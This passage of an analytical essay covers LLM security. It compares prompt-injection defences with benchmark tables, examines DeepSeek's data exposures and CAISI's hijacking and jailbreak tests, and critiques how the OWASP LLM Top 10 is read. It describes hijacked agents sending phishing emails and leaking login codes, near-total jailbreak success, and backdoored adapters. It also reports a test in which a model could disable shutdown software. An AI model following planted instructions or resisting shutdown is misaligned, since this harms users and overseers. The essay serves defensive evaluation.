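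Some researchers remove the safeguards to avoid this problem. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested Gemini models with the safety classifiers and the defences outside the model switched off. Its rates are for the model alone, so they are more useful to a developer who has to supply the defences than to someone using a finished product.

The choice of attacker can also bias comparisons between models. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan recorded 85 agent sessions, planted text in each, and replayed them with Beam from that point. The report warns against comparing the results across models, because a replayed session can make a different model behave unexpectedly and because Gray Swan had trained its attacker against Claude models.

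A model's name may refer to more than its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two configurations. Fable has additional safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, which have a different purpose from injection defences. A reader who sees both names in a table of results could easily take them for two different models.

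### Lost usefulness and adaptive attackers

Developers who prefer training a model to resist injection over isolating it usually argue that isolation makes an agent less useful. The CaMeL results support this argument. CaMeL is also slow, taking about 13 times as long as an unprotected agent in a subset of tests by Li and colleagues. Some tasks also require an agent to follow outside instructions, for example when a website emails a verification code and explains where to enter it.

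Training a model to ignore planted instructions can also make it less useful. Li and colleagues compared several defences on Llama 3.3 70B. StruQ and SecAlign use this kind of training. Li and colleagues' own defence, ToolFence, turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, such as one payment to a named account, and ordinary code checks each tool call against the list. If a necessary step is missing from the list, a separate model can approve it. The last column gives results for AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over several records that the agent reads during a long task.

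| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks (AgentDojo) | Successful attacks (AgentDojo) | Successful attacks (AgentLAB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 15.5% | 82.1% |
| StruQ | 50.2% | 3.4% | 52.3% |
| SecAlign | 48.1% | 1.5% | 45.6% |
| CaMeL | 37.1% | 0% | 40.2% |
| ToolFence | 57.5% | 0% | 38.3% |

StruQ and SecAlign lowered task completion by 10 to 12 points, about half as much as CaMeL did, while ToolFence lowered it by 2. Strict checks outside the model therefore don't have to make an agent much less useful, although this result comes from ToolFence's own inventors. In the AgentLAB column, about 40% of attacks still succeeded against CaMeL and ToolFence.

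The case against training is that it fails when attackers adapt. More training data does not necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools, one of which had found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the model with more training examples, and on 11 against the other model. With so few tasks, the difference could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words.

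The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. But attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks.

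For an agent that can send money or publish files, this failure is a more serious objection than the usefulness lost to isolation. Developers can measure lost usefulness before release, and users will notice when a task fails, but a gap in trained resistance may stay hidden. CaMeL's zeros on AgentDojo also come from fixed attacks, but its central guarantee comes from separating the planner from untrusted text, so rewording that text does not defeat it. An adaptive attacker would have to find an error in the interpreter or use a route that the guarantee does not cover.

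For an assistant that only reads web pages and answers questions, the main risk is a false answer. CaMeL's reading model can be fooled as easily as any other, so better training is one of the few remaining defences, though it is also weakest against this kind of attack. In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attackers who wanted only to change the agent's answer succeeded 40.57% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 81.43% against GPT-5.5, compared with 7.90% and 28.52% when the attack required the agent to change something in an application.

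## One name for a model, an app and a company: DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose parent is the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its chatbot, which most people use through a phone app, is also called DeepSeek, and so are its models, such as DeepSeek-R1. The models have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them without the company's involvement. Developers can instead use DeepSeek's hosted API, which lets their programs send text to a model on DeepSeek's servers and receive the answer.

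R1 appeared in January 2025, and DeepSeek's app quickly became the most downloaded on Apple's App Store. Within weeks, researchers reported an exposed database, an app that sent data without encryption, and a model that was easy to jailbreak. The press covered all three as security problems with "DeepSeek", but only the last affected people running a downloaded copy of R1 offline.

### An open database

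Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's publicly accessible computers and within minutes found a database that required no password. One of its tables held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January 2025, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys. An intruder could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have copied passwords and files from the server. The researchers looked only at the database's contents and told DeepSeek, which promptly secured it.

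An ordinary database query was enough to read the chats, so training R1 better would not have prevented the exposure. Wiz concluded that the immediate risks of AI applications come from "the infrastructure and tools supporting them".

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that sorts news reports automatically. Its entry *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) classes the leak as an "AI Incident" and calls the AI system's involvement "clear". This classification is reasonable for counting harms to people who use AI products, but it would not help a company decide whether to download R1, because the fault lay in a server that the company would never use.

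### The phone app

In early February NowSecure (2025), which tests mobile apps, advised organisations to remove DeepSeek's iPhone app from their employees' phones. The app bypassed App Transport Security, the iPhone feature that makes apps encrypt their connections. Its code contained encryption keys that anyone who took the app apart could find, and it sent data to a cloud platform run by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. NowSecure had not analysed the Android app. University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) confirmed that transport encryption was missing and warned of eavesdropping.

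DeepSeek could fix the encryption by updating the app, but an update would not change where the data goes, because company policy determines that. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, notes that under DeepSeek's privacy policy the company stores in China the data it collects from users of its cloud-hosted models, including chat histories and keystroke patterns.

NowSecure suggested running the model's weights oneself, or using a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft, instead of the app. It added that with either option, the censorship built into the model would remain unless someone customised the model.

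Other accounts make it harder to separate the app's risks from the model's. OECD's *DeepSeek AI App Exposes Unencrypted User Data, Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* (2025) presents the app's poor encryption and the jailbreaks together as the reason for government bans. Removing the app from officials' phones protects their data, but it does not stop anyone from jailbreaking the model on another computer. A report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party distinguishes the app, which sends data to China, from the model, which censors its answers, but then calls "DeepSeek" as a whole a profound threat to national security.

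### CAISI's tests of the weights

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST summarises the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared the models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights locally rather than using the developer's hosted interface. The evaluation therefore did not cover DeepSeek's app, servers or handling of data.

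In one set of tests, CAISI measured agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection against an agent. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login credentials. NIST's summary gives only the ratio, but Ticong includes rates for one attack. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models.

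These tests measure f in the formula p = r × f × e. If the ratio of 12 held in a company's own application, replacing a US model with R1-0528 would make a successful hijacking 12 times as likely. To compensate, the company would need checks that let through only a twelfth as many harmful actions.

When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the US models.

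All three findings matter to a company that runs these weights on its own servers, because CAISI tested the weights in much the same way. The exact rates would depend on the company's instructions, tools and filters. The results are less certain for customers of DeepSeek's hosted interface, where DeepSeek can add its own filters. In a later evaluation of another Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI warned that tests through developers' interfaces could give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

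In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accuses NIST of deliberately blurring three situations: using DeepSeek's app or interface, running the weights locally, and using a copy hosted by another company. He makes uncensored models and objects to the report's politics. NIST's announcement does invite confusion. It quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous", which goes far beyond what a test of downloaded weights can establish. But the hijacking and jailbreak tests did not mix the three situations.

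Hartford also invites readers to run the weights at home with a network monitor to confirm that they send no data anywhere. This test does not address hijacking, which becomes a danger once the user connects the model to a mailbox or other tools.

His complaint that CAISI left out other open models is only partly right, since CAISI tested gpt-oss, which has open weights. But NIST's summary combines the US models into one figure for each security test, so it does not show how gpt-oss did. The gap could therefore reflect how much DeepSeek spent on safety training, as Hartford suggests, or a wider difference between open and closed models.

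### Three users

Three invented examples show different ways to use DeepSeek. Ana asks the phone app about her health. Ben's firm uses the hosted interface in an agent that sorts customers' email and sends replies. Chloe's hospital runs the weights on a computer with no internet connection, where the model summarises patients' letters and files them.

| Finding | Ana: phone app | Ben: hosted interface | Chloe: weights offline |
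|---|---|---|---|
| Open database | Exposed if the logs included her chats | Exposed if the logs included his firm's requests or keys | Not exposed |
| Weak encryption in the iPhone app | Exposed if she has an iPhone | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Data stored in China | Exposed | Exposed, as are his customers | Not exposed |
| Agent hijacking | Little exposure unless the app can act in her accounts | Exposed, as are customers whose email the agent can read | Exposed to false summaries and misfiled records, but not to theft over the internet |
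| Jailbreaks | Little exposure, because she is the only one typing | Exposed if customers can get harmful replies from the agent | Exposed only to misuse by hospital staff |
| Chinese state narratives | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed unless someone customises the model |

Chloe avoids the first three problems because DeepSeek never receives the hospital's data. But the hospital now has to protect its own logs, and it could leave a database open just as DeepSeek did. If Ben moved to a copy of the model hosted by Microsoft, DeepSeek would no longer receive his customers' email, but the model would be about as likely to follow a planted instruction as before.

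The users also differ in what they can fix. Ana can only delete the app or wait for DeepSeek to improve it. Ben can restrict what his agent may send. Chloe's hospital can do the same, and could also retrain the model.

The table leaves out people who use none of these products. Someone who wants help with a crime can download the weights and remove the model's refusals without a jailbreak. CAISI therefore treats jailbreak rates for open models as a lower bound on how easy they are to misuse. Anyone could be a victim, and no change that Ana, Ben or Chloe makes will protect them.

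### Newer DeepSeek models

Results for R1 do not automatically apply to later models that share the DeepSeek name. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models in capability. It was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found the best DeepSeek model more expensive than a comparable US one. The new evaluation included no hijacking or jailbreak results, and an improvement in V4 Pro's capability or price is not evidence about its security.

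Ten days later, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published jailbreak tests of the same model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that V4 Pro refused every harmful request when they asked directly. With three kinds of jailbreak, they succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area they tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism. One of the jailbreaks was already public and had worked on an earlier DeepSeek model.

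They ran these tests through DeepSeek's official interface, so the results apply directly to users like Ben. Whatever filters DeepSeek had placed around the model did not stop the attacks. Users like Chloe have the same weights without those filters and are unlikely to be better protected. DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service, but as Struppek and colleagues note, it cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

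CAISI included DeepSeek V4 in the security tests for its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It placed hijacking attempts in simulated emails, calendar events and documents. None of the 31 publicly available attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated, including DeepSeek's. When an automated attacker adapted to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open models but not for as long as the closed US models.

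In those comparisons, CAISI tested the US models with their developers' system-level safeguards switched on. It tested the Chinese models without added safeguards, because a company hosting those models itself would receive them that way. This is fair to a buyer choosing between the two, but some of the gap may come from the US companies' filters rather than their models' weights. A company that hosts a Chinese model could add its own filters.

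DeepSeek has since paid for an outside evaluation of a later version of V4 Pro, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that the evaluation found gains but that the safeguards can still be bypassed. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the controls are stronger than in earlier versions but that the model can still disable software meant to shut it down.

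These last tests check whether people can keep control of the model, which is a different sense of "safety" from protecting a user's data against theft. Improvements in a new version do not reach everyone at once. DeepSeek can switch its own app and interface to the new weights, but a hospital that downloaded the old weights will keep running them until someone replaces them.

### What the bans cover

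Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025, and in February Representative Josh Gottheimer proposed a similar rule for federal agencies, modelled on an earlier ban on TikTok (Fortune, 2025). TikTok does not offer downloadable weights, so a rule designed for it did not need to mention them.

The full title of U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) describes it as a bill "to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies", but its text is narrower. The bill would require agencies to remove any "covered application", which it defines as DeepSeek's app and any "successor application or service" from High-Flyer or an entity that High-Flyer owns. It includes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers.

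If Ana, Ben and Chloe all worked for federal agencies, the bill would clearly cover Ana's app. Ben's case is uncertain because the hosted interface is a service, but "successor" suggests something that replaces the app, and the interface already existed. The definition probably wouldn't cover Chloe's weights, because a file of weights is neither an application nor a service, and her own agency would have built the software around it. It probably wouldn't cover a copy hosted by Microsoft either, since Microsoft would be providing the service. A Senate bill, Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, has the same definition.

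Congress Docket's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) lists no action on the House bill since its introduction. According to PBS, Representative Darin LaHood, one of the sponsors, described the bill as a ban on the app on federal workers' phones. The bill would probably leave downloaded weights in place, and the results that CAISI published in September 2025 concern those weights.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader bill that would bar the import or export of any AI technology from China, according to Newsday. That could easily include a model's weights.

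There are good arguments for a broad ban. An agency can enforce a rule against everything called DeepSeek without working out how each office uses it, and officials who confuse the app with the model cannot make a serious mistake as a result. CAISI's results also show that the weights carry risks of their own, and no scanner can reliably rule out a backdoor in them. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, argues that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds and shapes it. If so, moving the weights to an American server does not remove those risks.

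Banning DeepSeek is less simple than it seems, however. An IT department can find an app on a phone or block a web address, but it may not know that a supplier's product contains DeepSeek's weights under another name. A ban on one company would also miss other Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, which Stanford HAI describes as widely used by developers around the world. A ban on all Chinese models would also rule out offline uses that send no data to China and give an attacker no tools to exploit. And it could lead agencies to trust whatever they use instead, although attackers in the public contest that NIST helped to analyse hijacked all 13 frontier models at least once.

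For ordinary government work, the evidence supports banning DeepSeek's app and hosted service by name, because the company receives the data in both cases. The rule for the weights should instead depend on how a model performs in hijacking tests and what the agency's software allows it to do, and it should apply to models from any country. The case for banning the weights as well is strongest where a hidden backdoor could do severe damage. NIST reported no evidence of a backdoor, as Hartford says, but an agency facing that risk still has to judge whether the developer, or a government with power over it, would have a reason to plant one.

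## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and its shortened name

The *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* is the best-known list of LLM security risks. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that has published free guidance on software security for more than 20 years. Its original "Top 10" ranks the risks of web applications. Many people, including some at OWASP, call the newer list the "LLM Top 10", which leaves out "Applications", the word that describes its scope.

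### Three editions

OWASP started the project in May 2023, when companies were adopting LLMs quickly and had almost no systematic guidance on securing them, according to Trend Micro's *「OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications」2025年版のリスク概説* (2025). Nearly 500 people joined the team, which wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten through several rounds of voting. OWASP (2023) addressed version 1.1 of the list to people who design and build "applications and plug-ins leveraging LLM technologies". The stated scope has stayed the same. OWASP (2024) refers to security issues "specific to AI applications", and OWASP (2026) to risks facing "applications powered by large language models".

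The second edition came out in November 2024 but carries the year 2025, and the third came out in August 2026. OWASP gives each entry a number that reflects its rank:

| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
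| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
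| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

"LLM06" has therefore meant three different things. A supplier that reported passing its LLM06 tests in 2025 had checked what its agent was allowed to do, but a customer who looks up the number today will think the supplier checked for runaway costs. Respan, a company that sells security tests for agents, advises testers to record the edition with every finding. OWASP's own website can also lead readers to the wrong edition. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) found in August that the main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although another page offered the new one.

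Two of the 2023 entries no longer exist separately. One of them, Insecure Plugin Design, covered plugins that accept unsafe input or fail to control access. Its concerns now fall under Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from. A mistake in the tool's own code, such as the lockdown-mode error in GitHub's MCP server, fit under Insecure Plugin Design but doesn't clearly fit either of these entries.

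The 2023 entry Model Theft covered the copying of a company's private model. OWASP merged it into Unbounded Consumption, reasoning that an attacker can clone a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Limits on use make such cloning harder, but they don't stop an intruder from copying the weights file from a server, which Model Theft also covered.

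System Prompt Leakage, new in 2025, became Hidden Context Exposure in 2026. The old name referred only to the developer's instructions, while the new entry also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents, and anything else in the context that the user is not meant to see. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the advice to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". A leaked tool description may do no harm by itself, but it can help an attacker write a better injection.

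### Sorting the ten entries

The table below sorts the 2026 entries by which part of a product contains the flaw. This sorting is not OWASP's. "Both together" means that every incident needs both the model and the application. "Mixed" means that the entry groups separate flaws, some in the model and some in the application.

| 2026 entry | Where the flaw is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | Both together | The model follows planted text, but the application supplies that text and the means to act on it |
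| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | Mixed | A model can repeat private training data; an application can fetch files that the user has no right to see |
| 3. Excessive Agency | Application | The developer grants tools, permissions or independence that the task does not need |
| 4. Supply Chain | Mixed | The tampered part may be a model's weights or an ordinary software package |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | Mixed | Planted training examples change the weights; planted documents change only what the application retrieves |
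| 6. Unbounded Consumption | Application | The service lacks limits on requests, computation or spending |
| 7. Misinformation | Both together | The model produces a false statement, and a person or program relies on it |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | Both together | The model reveals text that the application placed in its context |
| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Application | The fault is in how the application stores and searches documents |
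| 10. Improper Output Handling | Application | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

No entry is a problem with the model alone. Misinformation comes closest, since the model's weights produce the false statements and better training reduces them. But OWASP's definition also requires the output to look credible enough to influence a decision. If a program checks each answer against a reliable database before anyone sees it, the same error does no damage. Under the entry's 2023 name, Overreliance, the fault lay with the people and systems that trusted the answer. The new name refers to the answer itself, although Eric reports that OWASP still treats the problem as a failure of the whole system.

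Entry 9 concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that many applications use to represent text when searching documents. The application finds passages whose embeddings are similar to the embedding of the user's question. If two customers share one store and the search does not separate their files, one may receive the other's. An attacker who obtains the embeddings may also be able to reconstruct some of the original text. Both problems can occur even if the model that answers the question works correctly.

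The three mixed entries are the hardest to use, because the label alone is not enough to determine who has to act. Suppose a hospital's chatbot reveals a patient's address, which is Sensitive Information Disclosure. If the model learned the address in training, every application that uses those weights has the flaw, and the hospital can only filter the output or change models. If the application fetched a record without checking the user's permissions, the hospital can fix its search. The entry also covers leaks through logs, so it seems to include DeepSeek's open database.

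The supply-chain cases are alike in how the flaw arrives. A company may download a model together with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. The adapter may contain a backdoor, which is a flaw in the model, or the download may include malicious code, which is ordinary malware. A compromised website that converts models between formats could introduce either.

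Data and Model Poisoning puts planted training examples and planted documents under one label, although they need different fixes. It also overlaps with Supply Chain, since a poisoned model uploaded to a sharing site fits both. The 2023 title, Training Data Poisoning, referred more clearly to attacks on the model's weights, though that entry also covered embeddings. The 2026 entry adds fine-tuning that deliberately removes a model's safety behaviour.

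OWASP also sorts the entries by their role in an attack. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that has three rings, with entry points on the outside, "amplifiers" in the middle and final damage at the centre. The amplifiers turn a small success, such as a misleading sentence, into a large one, such as stolen data. There are four, three of which are faults of the application: Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling.

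### How OWASP ranked the 2026 entries

OWASP ranked the risks in the first two editions by its contributors' votes alone. For the third, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and classified the 6,639 (86%) that had enough detail. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%, so that one year of imperfect records could not override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

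Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, with support from both the vote and the incident count. Unbounded Consumption rose furthest, from tenth to sixth. The two measures differed most on Misinformation, which finished seventh after ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident count. The choice of databases may explain part of this gap, because a database of AI harms includes errors that a model made without being attacked, while security practitioners think mainly about attackers.

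Prompt Injection came first in the vote, but the incident count alone would have left it out of the top ten. A weighted average of the two ranks would not have kept it in first place. Even at 11th by incidents, the highest rank outside the top ten, it would have averaged 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure ranked similarly in both, and would have averaged 2 if it was second in each. OWASP must therefore have combined something more detailed than ranks, such as each entry's share of the vote, or made a further judgment.

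Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low incident count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims did not notice the attacks, which is likely with thefts like EchoLeak, or if the people classifying incidents filed them by result, so that a theft through a planted email was recorded as data disclosure. Invicti goes too far in concluding that low counts "mean the defenses are working".

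An entry's rank also does not show where to start repairs. EchoLeak involved Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Improper Output Handling. Improper Output Handling now explicitly covers chat windows that automatically load images named in a model's answer. It has fallen five places to last on the list, but output handling was where Microsoft could most easily have stopped EchoLeak.

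### The model as a component and the model as an actor

OWASP also has a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, first published in December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI?*. The 2026 edition of the LLM list is the first to distinguish the two. The LLM list applies when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies when the model can call tools, keep memory between sessions, and act on other systems.

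This line separates applications by how much they allow a model's output to do. It does not separate models from applications, because both lists deal with a model inside an application. A model is a component in a program that only summarises CVs, but the same model becomes an actor if the program can also use the recruiter's mailbox. A firm could make that change in an afternoon by connecting a tool, without changing the model.

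OWASP's own entries do not fit neatly into either list. Excessive Agency is third on the component list, although it is mostly about tools and permissions. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) quotes an example from the 2026 Prompt Injection entry, in which text planted in an issue tracker "makes the user's LLM act under its own elevated credentials". The entry credits Invariant Labs, whose attack on a GitHub user's agent involved a model acting through tools. OWASP recommends reading both lists, which is sensible for anyone whose product could fall under either.

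Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* offers a more practical approach. A company asks whether each AI component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. The answers help identify the relevant list and show how much damage a mistake could do.

Other guides divide the two lists differently from OWASP. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026), published a week before the new edition, assigns the LLM list to "the model layer" and the agentic list to "the execution layer". A company that followed this description might give the LLM list to its model supplier and the agentic list to its own developers. Nobody would then check the application's search permissions or its handling of output, which are both on the LLM list but outside the model supplier's control.

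### How "Applications" disappears

OWASP helped create this confusion. The cover of the 2023 edition has the full title, but the file's name leaves out "Applications", and the web address on the cover is "LLMtop10". OWASP's page for the 2026 edition has the heading "OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026", and the description below it gives the full title. The heading on the main page that Eric saw in August referred to "LLMs and Gen AI Apps", as if the list covered two separate things.

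Companies that write about the list have gone further. Trend Micro, which sponsors the OWASP project, has a page called *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) has the subtitle "From Model Risks to Agentic Security", which suggests that the older editions were about models. CrowdStrike contrasts the risks of web applications with "LLM risks" and puts model behaviour first among the LLM risks, although it also mentions tools and autonomous actions.

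The shortened name is harmless to readers who know the full title. It causes problems when people treat the ten entries as properties of a model and try to score models on them.

### Ten Llama models and 100 prompts

*Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, January 2026) tested ten of Meta's Llama models against the 2025 edition of the list. Five were general-purpose models, and five were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trains to label text as safe or unsafe. Shahin and Alsmadi wrote 100 hostile prompts, ten for each OWASP entry, using 23 techniques such as role-play and encoded text.

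The researchers showed each prompt to a model and asked, "is this prompt safe or not?", rather than using the prompts to attack the model in the usual sense. The model could reply with up to ten tokens. If the reply contained the word "unsafe", the researchers counted the prompt as detected.

| Model | Prompts detected |
|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 66% |
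| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 33% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B-INT8 | 28% |
| Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision | 28% |
| Llama-Guard-2-8B | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% |

Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that small, specialised models often provide better security than large general ones, and that training a model to follow instructions is essential. The results give limited support for either conclusion. The second-best model, Llama-3.2-1B, lacks the "Instruct" label that marks instruction-trained versions. The two models that scored zero may have recognised nothing, or may have continued the text without using the word "unsafe". Shahin and Alsmadi acknowledge that the general-purpose models were only approximating a task that Llama Guard was built to do.

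They also report no false alarm rate. All 100 prompts were hostile, so a program that answered "unsafe" to everything would have scored 100%. False alarms matter a great deal if a company uses a model as a filter. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 10,000 messages a day, ten of them attacks, and that its filter detects 76% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages. Each day, the filter would stop seven or eight attacks and block about 500 messages from ordinary users.

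The larger problem is that the researchers treat detecting an attack as evidence of resisting it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled all ten prompt-injection examples unsafe, and they call it "highly resilient" to direct prompt injection. But a model may classify an attack correctly when asked about it and still follow the same text while summarising a web page. The same model detected none of the ten attempts to extract a system prompt, and they describe it as almost entirely vulnerable to this, although the test did not measure whether it would reveal one. With ten examples per entry, even the detection scores are rough. If the examples were a random sample of such attacks, ten out of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and none out of ten with a rate as high as 26%, each at 95% confidence.

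### What a test of a model alone can measure

A better test of a model could measure part of what several entries cover. For Prompt Injection, researchers can plant instructions in documents and count how often the model follows them, to estimate f in the formula p = r × f × e for that kind of attack. For Misinformation, they can count false answers. For Sensitive Information Disclosure, they can check whether the model repeats private text from its training data, and for Hidden Context Exposure, whether it reveals a secret they placed in its context. They can also measure how much computation a single prompt can trigger, which is part of Unbounded Consumption.

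These results do not cover the part of each risk that comes from the application, such as what the developer wrote in the system prompt. For Data and Model Poisoning, someone with the model's weights can search imperfectly for a backdoor, but that search would not find a false document among a company's stored files. The same search covers a small part of Supply Chain, and the rest requires records of where each file came from and who changed it.

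Testing the model alone can reveal almost nothing about three entries. The model does not determine which permissions a developer grants (Excessive Agency), how the application searches its documents (Vector and Embedding Weaknesses) or whether other software checks the output (Improper Output Handling). A test could show how often a model requests an unnecessary action or writes unsafe code, which affects how often a fault in the application leads to harm, but it would not show whether the application has that fault.

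Shahin and Alsmadi nevertheless give models scores for all ten entries. Llama-3.2-1B scored 100% on Supply Chain because it labelled ten prompts on that subject unsafe. It could do this even if a criminal had tampered with the copy a company downloaded. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90% on output handling in a test with no browser, database or other program to receive its output. A buyer who saw these scores under the name "LLM Top 10" could believe that choosing the right model had dealt with both risks.

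Respan recommends testing the application as users will receive it, with its instructions, document search and tools attached. It also says that testers need access to the build process to assess the Supply Chain and the Data and Model Poisoning entries, and that they should report which entries they could not test. Respan sells such tests, but its advice follows from the entries.

### The case for a short name and a mixed list

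Short names are common in this field. People call OWASP's original list the "OWASP Top 10" without mentioning web applications, and few think it covers all software. The LLM list's short name could mislead more easily, because people also choose, download and test an LLM by itself. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* uses the short name as its heading, but prevents this misunderstanding with one sentence that correctly defines the list as covering "applications built on large language models".

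The argument for keeping all ten risks in one list is stronger. A small team building a chatbot needs to know what can go wrong, and it may not know in advance which part is at fault. Separate lists for models and applications would divide attacks such as EchoLeak between them. The team might also skip the model list because it cannot retrain a model it rents.

Developers can often deal with a model's flaws only in the application. In 2023, OWASP wrote that there is "no fool-proof prevention within the LLM" against prompt injection. It recommended restricting what the model can access and asking the user to approve important actions. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an assistant that only needs to read email but uses a plugin that can also send it, so a planted message can make the assistant forward private mail. The 2025 entry also tells developers to have other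 systems, rather than an LLM, decide whether an action is allowed.

The main advice in the introduction to the 2026 edition is to stop trying to "build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. OWASP (2026) quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, as calling for "enforceable controls" on what AI systems can access, decide and do. Because this advice is about the systems around models, it would be odd to read the document as a ranking of models.

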